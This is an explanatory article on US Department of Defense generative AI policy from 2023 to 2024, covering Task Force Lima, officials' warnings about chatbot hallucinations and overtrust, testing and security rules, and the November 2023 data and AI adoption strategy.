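# Generative AI policy at the Pentagon under Lloyd Austin: Task Force Lima and the 2023 adoption strategy

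## Who made the policy and how Task Force Lima was created

Task Force Lima was a group inside the US Department of Defense (also known as the Pentagon and, since 2025, the Department of War) that studied generative artificial intelligence (AI) from August 2023 to December 2024. Its job was to work out where the armed forces could use generative AI safely and to recommend what the department should do about it. In November 2023, the department also published a strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI. Lloyd Austin was Secretary of Defense throughout, but his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, signed both the strategy and the document that created the task force.

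Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to a request. The task force dealt mainly with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, an LLM computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this process checks whether the answer is true. If a supply officer asks for the regulation on storing ammunition, the model may give a correctly formatted number for a regulation that does not exist, in wording as fluent as that of a correct answer. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

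The Pentagon had already worked on AI for years when OpenAI brought the technology to wide public attention by releasing ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. In April 2023 a senator on a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee spoke of the "seeming overnight success" of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. By June, *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI* (Klare and Rostampour, 2023) was describing an intense argument in Congress and among the public. Supporters of rapid adoption expected an economic and military advantage over China, while many experts warned against releasing powerful and untested technology too early.

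The department could hardly avoid taking a position on generative AI, because anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT and a unit could begin relying on it before senior officials had decided whether it should. There were also calls from outside the department for a six-month pause in development. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, rejected the idea in May 2023, arguing that adversaries overseas would not stop, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) reported. Craig Martell, the department's chief AI officer, did not back a pause either, although he told an audience that month that he was "scared to death" about how people might use such tools, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* (2023).

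People in the department were already testing generative AI and forming opinions about it before there was a policy. Hicks later told reporters that the Pentagon had begun experimenting with generative AI before ChatGPT, and that some parts of the department had built their own models and were testing them under human supervision, The Washington Times (2023) reported. In June 2023 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, said generative AI could make his people "better, faster, stronger". Other officials saw "limited utility" in it and worried about disinformation, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Explores Generative AI Utility in Combat*.

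### From Austin to Hicks to the AI office

Austin, a retired Army general, headed the department from January 2021 to January 2025. Hicks, the second-ranking official, ran much of the department's internal management, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) reported to her. The CDAO had begun operating only in June 2022 and had absorbed the older Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

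Martell was its first permanent chief. He had led AI projects at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft, and his official task was to speed up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI, as The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* noted. Radha Plumb took over from him in 2024, before the task force finished its work.

In practice, AI policy came out under Hicks's name. She signed the memo that set up Task Force Lima. The CDAO wrote the adoption strategy, and Hicks presented it to the press on November 2, 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). In late October 2024, she summed up the department's record since 2021 for a forum on responsible AI, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. She said the department had to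 move both rapidly and responsibly and did not have "the luxury of choosing one side or the other".

### The ethical principles and Austin's own words

Both Austin and Hicks inherited a standard for what "responsible" meant. In February 2020, under the previous administration, the department had adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months drafting the recommendations behind them, and the principles cover combat and noncombat uses alike. The official wording, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, comes down to this:

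- **Responsible:** people use judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and how it was made, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
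- **Governable:** the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a deployed system that behaves in ways nobody intended.

The department wrote these principles with narrower systems in mind, and they fit a general chatbot badly. The problem is clearest with the fourth, which calls for testing a system within a defined use. A program that recognizes vehicles in drone footage has such a use, and engineers can measure how often it gets the vehicle wrong. A chatbot answers questions on subjects as different as tax law and torpedoes, so engineers have no single use to test it for. The third principle is also hard to apply, because the buyer of a commercial model may be unable to inspect its training data. Hicks said in November 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models could not yet meet the principles.

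Stephen Losey pointed out in *Austin: AI Is Crucial for Military* (2021) that the principles offer general concepts but no specific rules for weapons. He added that senior officials had repeatedly declined to accept restrictions on AI decision-making, even over lethal action, because they feared falling behind rivals.

Austin made his fullest statement on AI in a speech on July 13, 2021, at a Washington conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recorded in DVIDS's *Austin Speaks at AI Technology Summit* (2021). He said the department had more than 600 AI projects under way, far more than a year earlier, and planned to put almost $1.5 billion into the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he called AI one of the top technology priorities in a $112 billion research and development request. He said the work was urgent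 because of China, which he called the "pacing challenge", and promised to compete with it without cutting corners on safety, security or ethics.

Austin then named all five principles in order. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To ‘Responsible AI’* (2021), which quotes him at greatest length, shows him turning some of them into promises. The department would use AI for "clearly defined purposes", which is the core of the fourth principle. It would not tolerate unintended bias, and it would "immediately adjust, improve, or even disable" any system that was not behaving as intended. That last promise is his most concrete statement about AI safety because it commits commanders to an action. It is harder to keep when a system's wrong answers read exactly like its right ones, because the failures are harder to notice.

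He was also frank about the department's weaknesses. He said that some troops left homes full of modern technology to work on "virtually obsolete" laptops, and that many new PhDs would never consider a job at the Pentagon.

The speech came sixteen months before ChatGPT's release, so it concerned AI in general. Austin's later references to AI are brief. In April 2024, Austin (2024) submitted written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in support of the fiscal year 2025 budget request, which included $1.8 billion for artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk. That December, in his *Keynote Address by Secretary of Defense, Hon. Lloyd J. Austin III* (2024) at the Reagan National Defense Forum, he reviewed four years of investment and put AI in a short list of cutting-edge capabilities, between cybersecurity and autonomous systems, before moving on to space budgets, command networks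 and the B-21 bomber. In the public record, Hicks and Martell spoke for the department on language models.

### The memo of August 10, 2023

Hicks announced the task force in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a two-page memo to the department's senior leaders, the heads of the combatant commands and the directors of the defense agencies. She used the first person ("I chartered") and did not mention Austin. She wrote that generative AI was growing in popularity, capability and impact around the world, and that it opened new opportunities "just as" it posed significant new risks. The department therefore had to explore whether the models' scale, speed and interactive abilities could help its missions, and find the right protections as it did so. Hicks wrote that the models produce content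 with a level of detail and "apparent coherence" that once required a human author.

Martell described the dangers more specifically in the press release the Department of Defense (2023) issued the same day. He mentioned national security risks from poorly managed training data, and he expected adversaries to use the technology and to try to disrupt American systems built on it.

Hicks gave the task force five things to do for the department:

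1. Speed up promising generative AI projects and solutions that several services could share.
2. Bring scattered research and development efforts together into one community, so that people could learn from each other's work.
3. Evaluate solutions across doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy.
4. Educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use.
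5. Coordinate the department's dealings on the subject with other agencies, foreign governments, universities, civil society and industry.

The third item follows a standard military checklist, which makes the job much broader. Besides materiel (buying the tool), the checklist covers training, such as whether an intelligence analyst knows when to distrust the tool's output, and doctrine, such as whether a commander may base an order on that output. A model could do well in a technical test and still fail in any of the other areas.

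The first item fits less well with the rest. Hicks asked one group both to push projects forward and to find out which of them were unsafe, and she placed it in an office whose stated purpose was to accelerate adoption. This arrangement had an advantage, because people who try to field a tool learn about faults that a distant reviewer would miss. But it also meant that the first judgment on risk would come from an organization with an interest in approving projects. Any balance had to come from the other offices Hicks brought in.

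Five Pentagon offices had relevant responsibilities. The policy office handled defense strategy and relations with allies and other agencies. Research and engineering handled technology strategy and prototypes, while acquisition and sustainment oversaw purchasing and contacts with industry. The intelligence and security office covered intelligence, counterintelligence and sensitive activities, and the chief information officer oversaw networks and cybersecurity. A single chatbot could easily involve most of them, because the department had to sign a contract, allow the software onto a network, and decide which secrets users could type into it.

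The CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate chaired the task force and handled its daily work. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, a member of the directorate, led the group as mission commander. His team drew on the secretary's senior staff, the Joint Staff, the armed services, other defense agencies and the intelligence community, with outside experts from industry and academia, according to the CDAO's announcement (2023). Lugo said the services and combatant commands were already "actively seeking" to use language models in intelligence, operational planning and business processes. He saw his role as setting priorities, cutting duplication and providing common technical support. The CDAO also opened a portal where people across the department and the federal government could submit use cases, or specific tasks a unit wanted a tool for, such as summarizing reports.

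### How a lesson was to become policy

The task force was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the use of generative AI, and to offer guidance and recommendations "for the relevant policy-making bodies to address". It therefore could not make rules for the department. Hicks laid out a process for making them that went through three bodies.

If, for example, an Air Force office tried a model for summarizing inspection reports and found that the summaries sometimes left out the word "not", the task force would record the problem and take it to the Responsible AI Working Council. There, the secretary's staff and the department's components (the services, commands and agencies) compared what they had learned. Each component could then change its own projects and policies without waiting for higher officials. Hicks asked the components to give their responsible AI officials the authority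 to make these changes.

If the problem called for a department-wide decision, the working council would pass it to the CDAO Council. From there it could go to the Deputy's Management Action Group, the senior management board that Hicks chaired. Under the memo, this last step would happen "as appropriate", which left a good deal of room for judgment about what to bring to her.

Under this arrangement, the task force could spread lessons fairly easily, but it was much harder to make anyone follow them. An Army command that disliked a recommendation from Lugo's group could ignore it until a body with authority over the command acted. In the memo, Hicks only "asked" the components to cooperate with the task force, although a request from the deputy secretary carries more weight than most.

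## What officials said about false answers, trust and security

Craig Martell, the department's AI chief until April 2024, urged caution about language models at a trade conference in Baltimore in May 2023, at the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas that August, and before a House subcommittee in March 2024. He feared that people would rely on the models where nobody could easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, but he never argued against using them.

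### Martell's argument

In Baltimore, where he made his "scared to death" remark, Martell said companies train ChatGPT to write fluently and with an air of authority, "so you believe it even when it's wrong", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023). He worried that adversaries would use such text for disinformation, which the United States had no tools to detect, and that the department's own people would trust the answers too much. Defense One reported that he asked the software vendors in the room to work on detecting such text as well as generating it.

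Others at the conference were calmer. The day before, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency, had opened his keynote with a software clone of his voice. Asked about Martell's remarks, he told reporters he was "not scared of generative AI".

Martell spoke at DEF CON on August 11, 2023, the day after Hicks signed the memo creating Task Force Lima. VentureBeat also quoted him as saying there, "We evolved to treat things that speak fluently as reasoning beings." This habit works tolerably well between people, since someone who talks easily about pumps has usually worked with them, but a language model's fluency isn't evidence of that kind of experience.

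He then pointed out that people often use a model for subjects they do not know, which he counted among its real attractions. But these users are the least able to spot a mistake, and checking the answer takes them a lot of mental effort. He asked his audience how easily they could find the false statements in 30 paragraphs of generated text.

The danger arises when a novice gets a fluent wrong answer, because they have no reason to question it. An expert would probably correct the error, and even a novice would ignore obvious gibberish. When Martell asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, it named him as the character played by Stephen Baldwin in the film *The Usual Suspects*, according to WeLiveSecurity (2023). That error was harmless because he already knew the right answer. He also called people who fail to check such output lazy, which seems unfair given that he had just explained why checking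 is so hard.

In March 2024 he told members of the House Armed Services Committee that it was dangerous to let novices replace experts by using AI (*The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations*, 2025). He expected the technology to work best for people who already knew their jobs. Representative Matt Gaetz disagreed, saying he saw many novices performing like experts once they had access to a language model. He also said he had used one company's chatbot to look for hallucinations in another's.

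Gaetz may well have been right about average performance, but Martell was worried about the exceptions, because a novice whose work usually improves with the model still cannot recognize when the model is wrong. Martell replied that he was "totally onboard" wherever people could check the output easily. The advice at DEF CON had been that a human must be involved when one model is used to check another. A second model can catch some errors, but if both were trained on the same mistaken text, both may give the same false answer.

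Martell also told the DEF CON audience that language models do not reason, and in 2024 he still dismissed the idea that AI was going to "reason for us" as hype. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, with proofs that separate software could check line by line, so the flat claim that they do not reason no longer describes them well.

His argument about trust still holds, because it requires only that models are sometimes wrong and that their errors look like correct answers. Researchers who tested five chatbots on health and medical questions found poor answers about half the time, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They acknowledged that their adversarial questions may have overstated the problem, and that results from five products may not apply widely because the field is moving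 so fast. A poor answer is also not always a false one. But the contrast with mathematics fits what Martell told Gaetz, because a formal proof can be checked easily and reliably, while a patient has no comparable way to check medical advice.

### What "five nines" would require

At DEF CON, Martell said that if a soldier in the field asks a model how to set up new equipment, "I need five nines" of correctness, or 99.999 percent. He imagined the model hallucinating an instruction to connect one part to another, after which "it blows up".

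Suppose that soldiers ask such a system 10,000 questions a day. At 99 percent accuracy it gives 100 wrong answers every day. At five nines it gives one wrong answer in about ten days. It is much harder to demonstrate the higher figure than to state it. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent test answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and this falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches roughly 3/*p*. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence therefore needs a faultless run of the following length:

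| Accuracy | Expected errors at 10,000 answers a day | Test answers needed, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 a day | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 10 a day | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 a day | about 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 in ten days | about 300,000 |

At two minutes per answer, an expert would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of work, to check the answers in the last row. The result would apply only to the version of the model tested and to questions like those in the test. Martell told the subcommittee that a model trained on peacetime data would get worse as a war changed the world around it, and that he wished the department had gone further in monitoring models after delivery.

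The number of wrong answers also depends on whether Martell's figure applies to whole answers or to each instruction within them. If an answer consists of 20 separate instructions and each is right 99.999 percent of the time, about two answers in every 10,000 will contain an error. That is two a day in the example above, twenty times as many as if the figure applied to whole answers.

He wanted the standard to vary with the use. In WeLiveSecurity's account of the talk, the right number of hallucinations might be zero for a life-and-death decision on the battlefield, while 20 percent might be acceptable in translating from English to German. The 20 percent figure looks generous even for translation, where the acceptable error rate depends on what the reader will do with the text. A rate that does no harm when someone wants the gist of a newspaper article could be disastrous in an order to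 an allied unit.

Captain Lugo gave an example of a harmful omission in February 2024. Some staff wanted a tool to summarize their email so that they would not have to read it all. That sounds great, he said, until the summary leaves out the one message telling you to be at a meeting with your boss, as Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* reported. Counting false statements would not reveal this omission, because every sentence in the summary could be true. The user would have no reason to suspect it and could discover it only by reading the emails.

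### Whether supervision solves the problem

Hicks said on November 2, 2023 that most commercial language models could not yet meet the ethical principles the department required for responsible operational use. According to Nextgov's *DOD’s new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption*, she also said the department had found many tasks where such tools could add value "with oversight", including debugging software, analyzing battle damage faster and "verifiably" summarizing documents.

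She was more hopeful about models that parts of the department had adapted with their own clean and secure data. In DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, she said some of these might make fewer factual errors than public tools, partly because developers could design them to cite their sources. She gave no measurements and said there was "much more evaluating to do". Citations mainly make errors easier to find and do not guarantee that a model makes fewer of them.

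Her two statements are compatible in principle. The principles hold people responsible for how they use AI, so a tool that is too unreliable to work alone could still be acceptable if a competent person reviews everything it produces. Whether that is enough depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a model gives 10,000 answers a day and 99 percent are right, a reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors reduces the daily total from 100 to 10, a large improvement for routine paperwork. To reach Martell's five nines (99.999 percent accuracy), reviewers would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, in text whose fluency makes them hard to notice.

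Hicks's examples also differ in how easily someone can check the model's work. A programmer can run corrected code to see whether it works, although the tests may miss some faults. A reader can check each statement in a summary against its cited source, but this does not reveal what the model left out. Checking a battle damage assessment may mean going back to the original images and reports, in which case the model has saved little time. Supervision therefore suits correcting code much better than assessing battle damage.

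Hicks said it would be premature to call most of the department's own models operational, but she also said that some people used them in their regular work. A staff officer who briefs a commander every morning from a generated summary relies on that summary even if the department doesn't call the system operational.

Later experience supported her view for modest tasks. By December 2024, Breaking Defense (2024) reported that hallucinations had not made the tools useless, and that people were using them to summarize regulations and draft procurement memos and supply plans. Someone who knows the subject can read this kind of work before anyone acts on it.

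### Turning the worry into a test

The task force planned to replace general arguments about trust with acceptability criteria and a maturity model. The criteria would set the performance a task required, and the maturity model would rate how well a language model performed the relevant skill. In November 2023, Lugo compared this with self-driving cars, whose abilities depend on the road. He said the acceptability criteria were like the road conditions, and the maturity rating showed whether a language model could handle them.

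In *Statement for the Record*, Martell (2024) said the department wanted its responsible AI work to produce "justified confidence," meaning trust based on measurable evidence that a model works within the limits its user needs. By this definition, a user who trusts a chatbot because it writes well does not have justified confidence.

To test Lugo's email tool under this scheme, staff could collect a large set of inboxes and mark every message that required action. The tool would summarize each inbox, and a tester would count the marked messages it omitted and the statements the emails did not support. The office responsible would set the acceptability criterion beforehand, perhaps one missed message in 1,000, and the tool would pass or fail by that limit. A separate trial would have to measure how many of the remaining errors users noticed, since the whole case for supervision depends on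 users noticing them.

Bill Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, described the planned product in March 2024. Version 1.0 would have five levels, based on how far a model handled accuracy and completeness on its own, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024). It would also include datasets for comparing models and a process for introducing a model of a given level into a user's work. The CDAO had received more than 35 industry proposals for building it. Streilein wanted the comparison with driving to remind users that a person remains responsible for whatever the machine does not handle. He said a language model was "not an oracle" and that users must always verify its answers.

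The comparison has a weakness, because drivers can usually see when the road turns to ice. Someone who asks a chatbot about leave rules and then about an unusual exception to them may not realize that the second question is much harder for the model. Breaking Defense quoted Martell as telling Congress that generative AI was "really at level three" on the driving scale, whatever its promoters claimed. In the official transcript, the remark reads more naturally as being about self-driving cars, so it is poor evidence of how he rated language models.

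Streilein promised the first version for the end of June 2024, but the CDAO does not appear to have published it or any numerical acceptability criteria. The office may have used drafts internally, but its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), issued that December, still listed limited testing techniques among the technology's problems. The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* still urges the CDAO to standardize safety thresholds for the AI it buys and to set up a repository of benchmarks. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was good enough or because the office wanted to use it.

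### The toolkit and the medical chatbots

On December 11, 2024, the CDAO released a generative AI version of its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments and tools to guide project leaders from design to use. The new version added 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI and a prescreening guide to help users decide whether they needed the technology, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, said adopting AI faster required leaders and troops to trust it.

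The prescreening question is useful because it comes before a team commits to a product. A unit that needs the exact wording of a regulation, for instance, may be better off with an ordinary search engine. But a toolkit of this kind mainly helps a team identify and document risks. The team still has to decide how many errors it will accept, and the CDAO's announcement included no figure for this.

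A test of medical chatbots came closer to Martell's request at DEF CON that hackers find out how the models break. The CDAO and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 participants, including military clinicians and healthcare analysts. They tested three popular language models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias and told participants to use realistic but fictional cases. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (January 2025) reported that the exercise produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

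The participants could recognize bad medical advice, which provided the expert check that Martell thought essential. The 800 findings are hard to interpret, however, because the participants were looking for faults, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many answers they examined. A department spokesperson said that some findings concerned demographic bias but gave few details. The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and the CDAO was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar tests.

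### Keeping secrets out of chatbots

Besides getting wrong answers, users might give a commercial chatbot information that should never leave the department. Two of the services issued rules before the Pentagon did. In a September 2023 memo, Jane Rathbun, the Navy's acting chief information officer, warned that language models save every prompt, according to Federal News Network. She did not recommend commercial models for operational use until the Navy had investigated and approved security controls. People had to review all output for hallucinations, and programmers had to test generated code away from live systems. She made the leaders of each organization accountable for violations.

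The Space Force went further on September 29, 2023, when its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, temporarily barred its members from putting government data into web-based generative AI tools without specific approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Space Force Pauses Generative AI Based on Security Concerns* (2023). Federal News Network described a wider ban on using the tools for any work publication, even if the information entered was already public. Costa still expected the technology to "revolutionize our workforce".

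Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, objected that a ban would push people to use chatbots on their personal devices, where the Space Force had less control. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* that about 500 Space Force members had used Ask Sage, a generative AI service designed for government, over six months without a reported security incident. Chaillan had developed Ask Sage, so he had an interest in the outcome, but his point about personal devices was reasonable, because a ban on office computers works only if people have another way to do the same job or decide to do without.

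The U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024) dates the department's interim guidance to October 15, 2023. The Pentagon did not publish the guidance, but a spokesperson described its main points in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The department preferred risk management to outright bans, and asked its components to document the risks of each use and justify the ones they accepted. It prohibited users from entering classified or controlled information into public tools, and required that anything they entered be approved for public release. Staff remained accountable for decisions they made with AI's help. The guidance advised them to cross-check all output and encouraged them to label documents written with the tools.

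Each service could adopt stricter rules. Lugo said he had known about the Space Force pause in advance and saw no reason to change it. He also saw some value in using public models for first drafts of documents unrelated to operations and wanted to keep experimenting with them.

Restricting input to public information does not remove all the risk. In February 2024, Lugo said a model might combine several harmless facts, such as scattered details of a unit's activities, and reveal where the unit would be and when. Analysts could already do this by hand, but a language model could do it much faster and with far more material. He added that, because models hallucinate, nobody could be sure whether an apparent secret in a model's answer was real. His team was writing a classification guide for such cases, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*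 (2024), and he said he could not call his mission complete without it.

By October 2024 the Marine Corps was telling its members about two language models authorized for government use, which gave them an alternative to public chatbots. An approved system helps keep prompts from reaching a commercial company, but it can still combine harmless documents into a sensitive answer. In December the CDAO was still recommending research on that problem.

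## How the November 2023 adoption strategy was meant to work

Less than three months after creating Task Force Lima, Hicks released a department-wide AI plan, the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). It replaced the 2018 AI Strategy and the 2020 Data Strategy. The 2018 strategy had called for central infrastructure for building AI, with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as its focal point. Under the 2023 strategy, every component of the department was to adopt AI for itself.

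Martell told reporters that building centrally made sense in 2018 because industry had not yet worked out how to sell companies a complete pipeline of tools for preparing data and for training, releasing and monitoring a model. By 2022 every major vendor sold one, so he wanted to "let any component use whichever" pipeline it needed, provided it followed common practices for evaluating models and for labeling and sharing data, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023).

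The strategy set out to improve the organization in which people deploy AI, rather than list AI systems to build. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), Martell explained that "what wins today might not win tomorrow". This approach was sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it made progress hard to judge, because organizational improvement is much harder to measure than the delivery of promised systems.

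### Outcomes, goals and the pyramid

The purpose of all this was "decision advantage", which the CDAO defined as a competitive condition with five outcomes:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace
- adaptive planning and use of forces
- fast, precise and resilient kill chains (the steps from finding a target to striking it)
- resilient supply and support
- efficient business operations

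These cover nearly everything the department does, so they offer little help in choosing between projects. The six goals are more practical:

1. Improve the quality and availability of data.
2. Deliver useful tools for business and for joint warfighting.
3. Strengthen governance and remove policy barriers.
4. Invest in federated infrastructure, meaning systems that components run separately but that can exchange data.
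5. Build partnerships with other agencies, universities, companies and allies.
6. Hire, train and keep people with digital skills.

The CDAO arranged the work in a pyramid called the AI Hierarchy of Needs, with good data at the base. To predict which trucks will break down, for example, the Army needs good repair records. If two depots use different numbers for the same part, or one enters repairs a month late, even an excellent model will make bad predictions. The strategy's appendix lists seven dimensions of data quality: accuracy, completeness, conformity to standards, consistency, uniqueness, integrity and timeliness. It also keeps the seven goals of the 2020 Data Strategy, under which data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure.

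The people who produce the data were to manage it as a product for others to use, rather than leave it all to a central team. A depot, for example, would be in charge of its own repair records. This gives responsibility to the people most likely to spot a mistake, although they may gain little from cleaning up records for someone else's model.

Analytics and metrics form the middle layer. For the trucks, these might be charts showing how many are out of service at each depot, and why. The top layer is responsible AI, meaning AI that is designed and used in line with the 2020 ethical principles while also producing better results. At this level the Army would have its prediction model, evidence of how often the model was right, and a mechanic who remained responsible for the repair.

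Data governance supports the lower layers, and assurance (testing, evaluation, validation and verification) supports the top. The press release listed these two processes as separate elements, which is why Nextgov described five tiers.

McKay reports in *U.S. Department of Defense Releases New AI Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption* that Martell said the layers were in logical rather than chronological order, and that the department would work on all of them at once. Otherwise it might have spent years cleaning its records before anyone tried a model.

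### Starting with a dashboard

The working method came from commercial software. Developers would release a simple version early, watch people use it, correct it and release it again, with testers and subject experts involved throughout. The CDAO wanted deployment to take hours or days instead of months or years.

In the Department of Defense's example, a user asks for an advanced decision model that can repeatedly explore variations on a scenario, and first gets a simple dashboard. A logistics planner, for instance, might want a model that recommends supply routes and recalculates them if a port closes. A dashboard of current stocks and shipments could be ready much sooner. After using it for a week, she might find that half the figures are out of date, or that her real problem is a shortage of trucks. The department would learn this before paying for a model that didn't meet her needs.

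Units that needed a tool were also to follow an order called "adopt-buy-create." They would first look for one that another part of the department already sponsored. If there was none, they would buy from industry, keeping the rights to their data and avoiding dependence on a single vendor. They would create their own only for defense-specific missions that existing products could not readily serve, such as real-time software embedded in military hardware. In *DoD Releases Additional Guidance on the Department's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring told contractors to look out for the resulting opportunities.

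This order saves scarce engineers for work that only the government can do. But a unit that approved a tool may have tested it for a different job, so another unit that adopts it still needs to test it for its own work.

For most infrastructure, leaders were to choose a shared service if their needs were similar to those of other organizations and the move was easy, and to keep their own systems if their needs were specialized. The CDAO made an exception by telling components to "seek to centralize certain AI development platforms". Too few people knew how to adapt AI systems safely, and spreading those people across dozens of platforms would have left most platforms short of expertise.

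This is hard to reconcile with Martell's promise that any component could choose its own pipeline. Components could pool their platforms, but the wording did not require them to. The department later dropped the Joint Common Foundation, a shared AI development platform that dated from the Joint AI Center. In September 2025, the CDAO said other tools now met the same needs, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has kept updating.

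### Learning from deployment

The CDAO acknowledged that wider use of AI would introduce technical vulnerabilities. The strategy's most debatable idea was to manage them "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning". The CDAO also expected each release to reduce risk a little further.

There is a good case for releasing a tool early to a small group. A laboratory test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and they cannot foresee everything that tired people with poor connections will do with the software. A small release can expose faults while few people depend on the tool. Waiting also keeps staff on the old method, which may be worse. The CDAO still reserved wide adoption for tools that had succeeded "after rigorous testing".

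But the method depends on errors being low-stakes, frequent and easy to notice. When a summary of a travel regulation is wrong, someone complains and a developer fixes it. But if software misidentifies a building and a commander orders a strike on it, people have died by the time developers can learn from the error.

Rare errors are also hard to learn from. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 uses and a headquarters uses it 50 times a day. On average, the first mistake will take 200 days to appear. If developers replace the tool every 30 days, each version gets 1,500 uses and has about a 14 percent chance of showing the mistake. With 5,000 uses a day, the mistake would appear after two days on average. Continuous deployment therefore suits popular office tools far better than specialized military ones. Even with a popular tool, developers learn nothing from mistakes that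 users do not notice, and Martell's main worry about language models was that users would miss them.

The department already had a stricter rule for autonomous weapons. Unless a system falls into an exempt category, several of the most senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, explained the rule in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024) and said that a weapon that is not safe and predictable "doesn't work". The rule meets the objection for the weapons it covers, but a program that summarizes intelligence for a targeting officer is not a weapon and would not need that review, even though an error in the summary could contribute to a strike.

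There is also some doubt about whether the department collects the feedback the method depends on. GAO asked ten components about one AI use case each, and three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A unit cannot learn much from deploying a tool it does not monitor. Four respondents said that no requirements for their case matched the department's responsible AI tenets. The ten selected cases cannot represent the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026.

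### Where generative AI fits

Hicks told reporters that the strategy included updates for advances in "federated environments, decentralized data management, generative AI and more", DefenseScoop reported. The first two items closely follow a sentence in the document, but generative AI has no counterpart, since the terms "generative AI" and "language model" don't appear in the running text. The phrase "foundational models" does appear, but it refers to basic analytics, not to the large general-purpose systems that the industry calls foundation models.

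Timing explains part of this. The department cleared the text for publication on June 27, 2023, six weeks before Hicks created Task Force Lima. But ChatGPT had been available for almost seven months when the text was cleared, and Martell had already spoken about it in public. Hicks's statement is only loosely true. The passages on buying commercial products and revising them often can apply to generative AI, and she had given the specific questions to the task force.

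The pyramid fits a commercial language model less well than it fits the Army's truck model. The truck model is trained on the Army's own repair records, so better records produce a better model. A commercial chatbot is already trained when the department buys it, largely on text that the department neither collected nor checked. The appendix includes a question about whether anyone could have "poisoned" (deliberately corrupted) the data, which a buyer cannot answer without seeing the training data. The CDAO also argued that good data governance would help keep unintended bias from spreading, but it does not remove bias that a model has already learned elsewhere.

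The department's own data still matters when a chatbot looks up official documents before answering. If those documents include an outdated leave regulation, the chatbot may report the wrong rule. Testers also need good records to know the right answer. But better records will not prevent a model from misstating an accurate document.

Using a commercial model depends mostly on assurance, at the top of the pyramid. The CDAO gave data quality a four-page appendix but assurance only a few sentences. The strategy also invited units with "clean, high-quality data" to look for commercial AI, although part of a chatbot's appeal is that a unit with poor records can start using it the same day.

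### What happened to the promises

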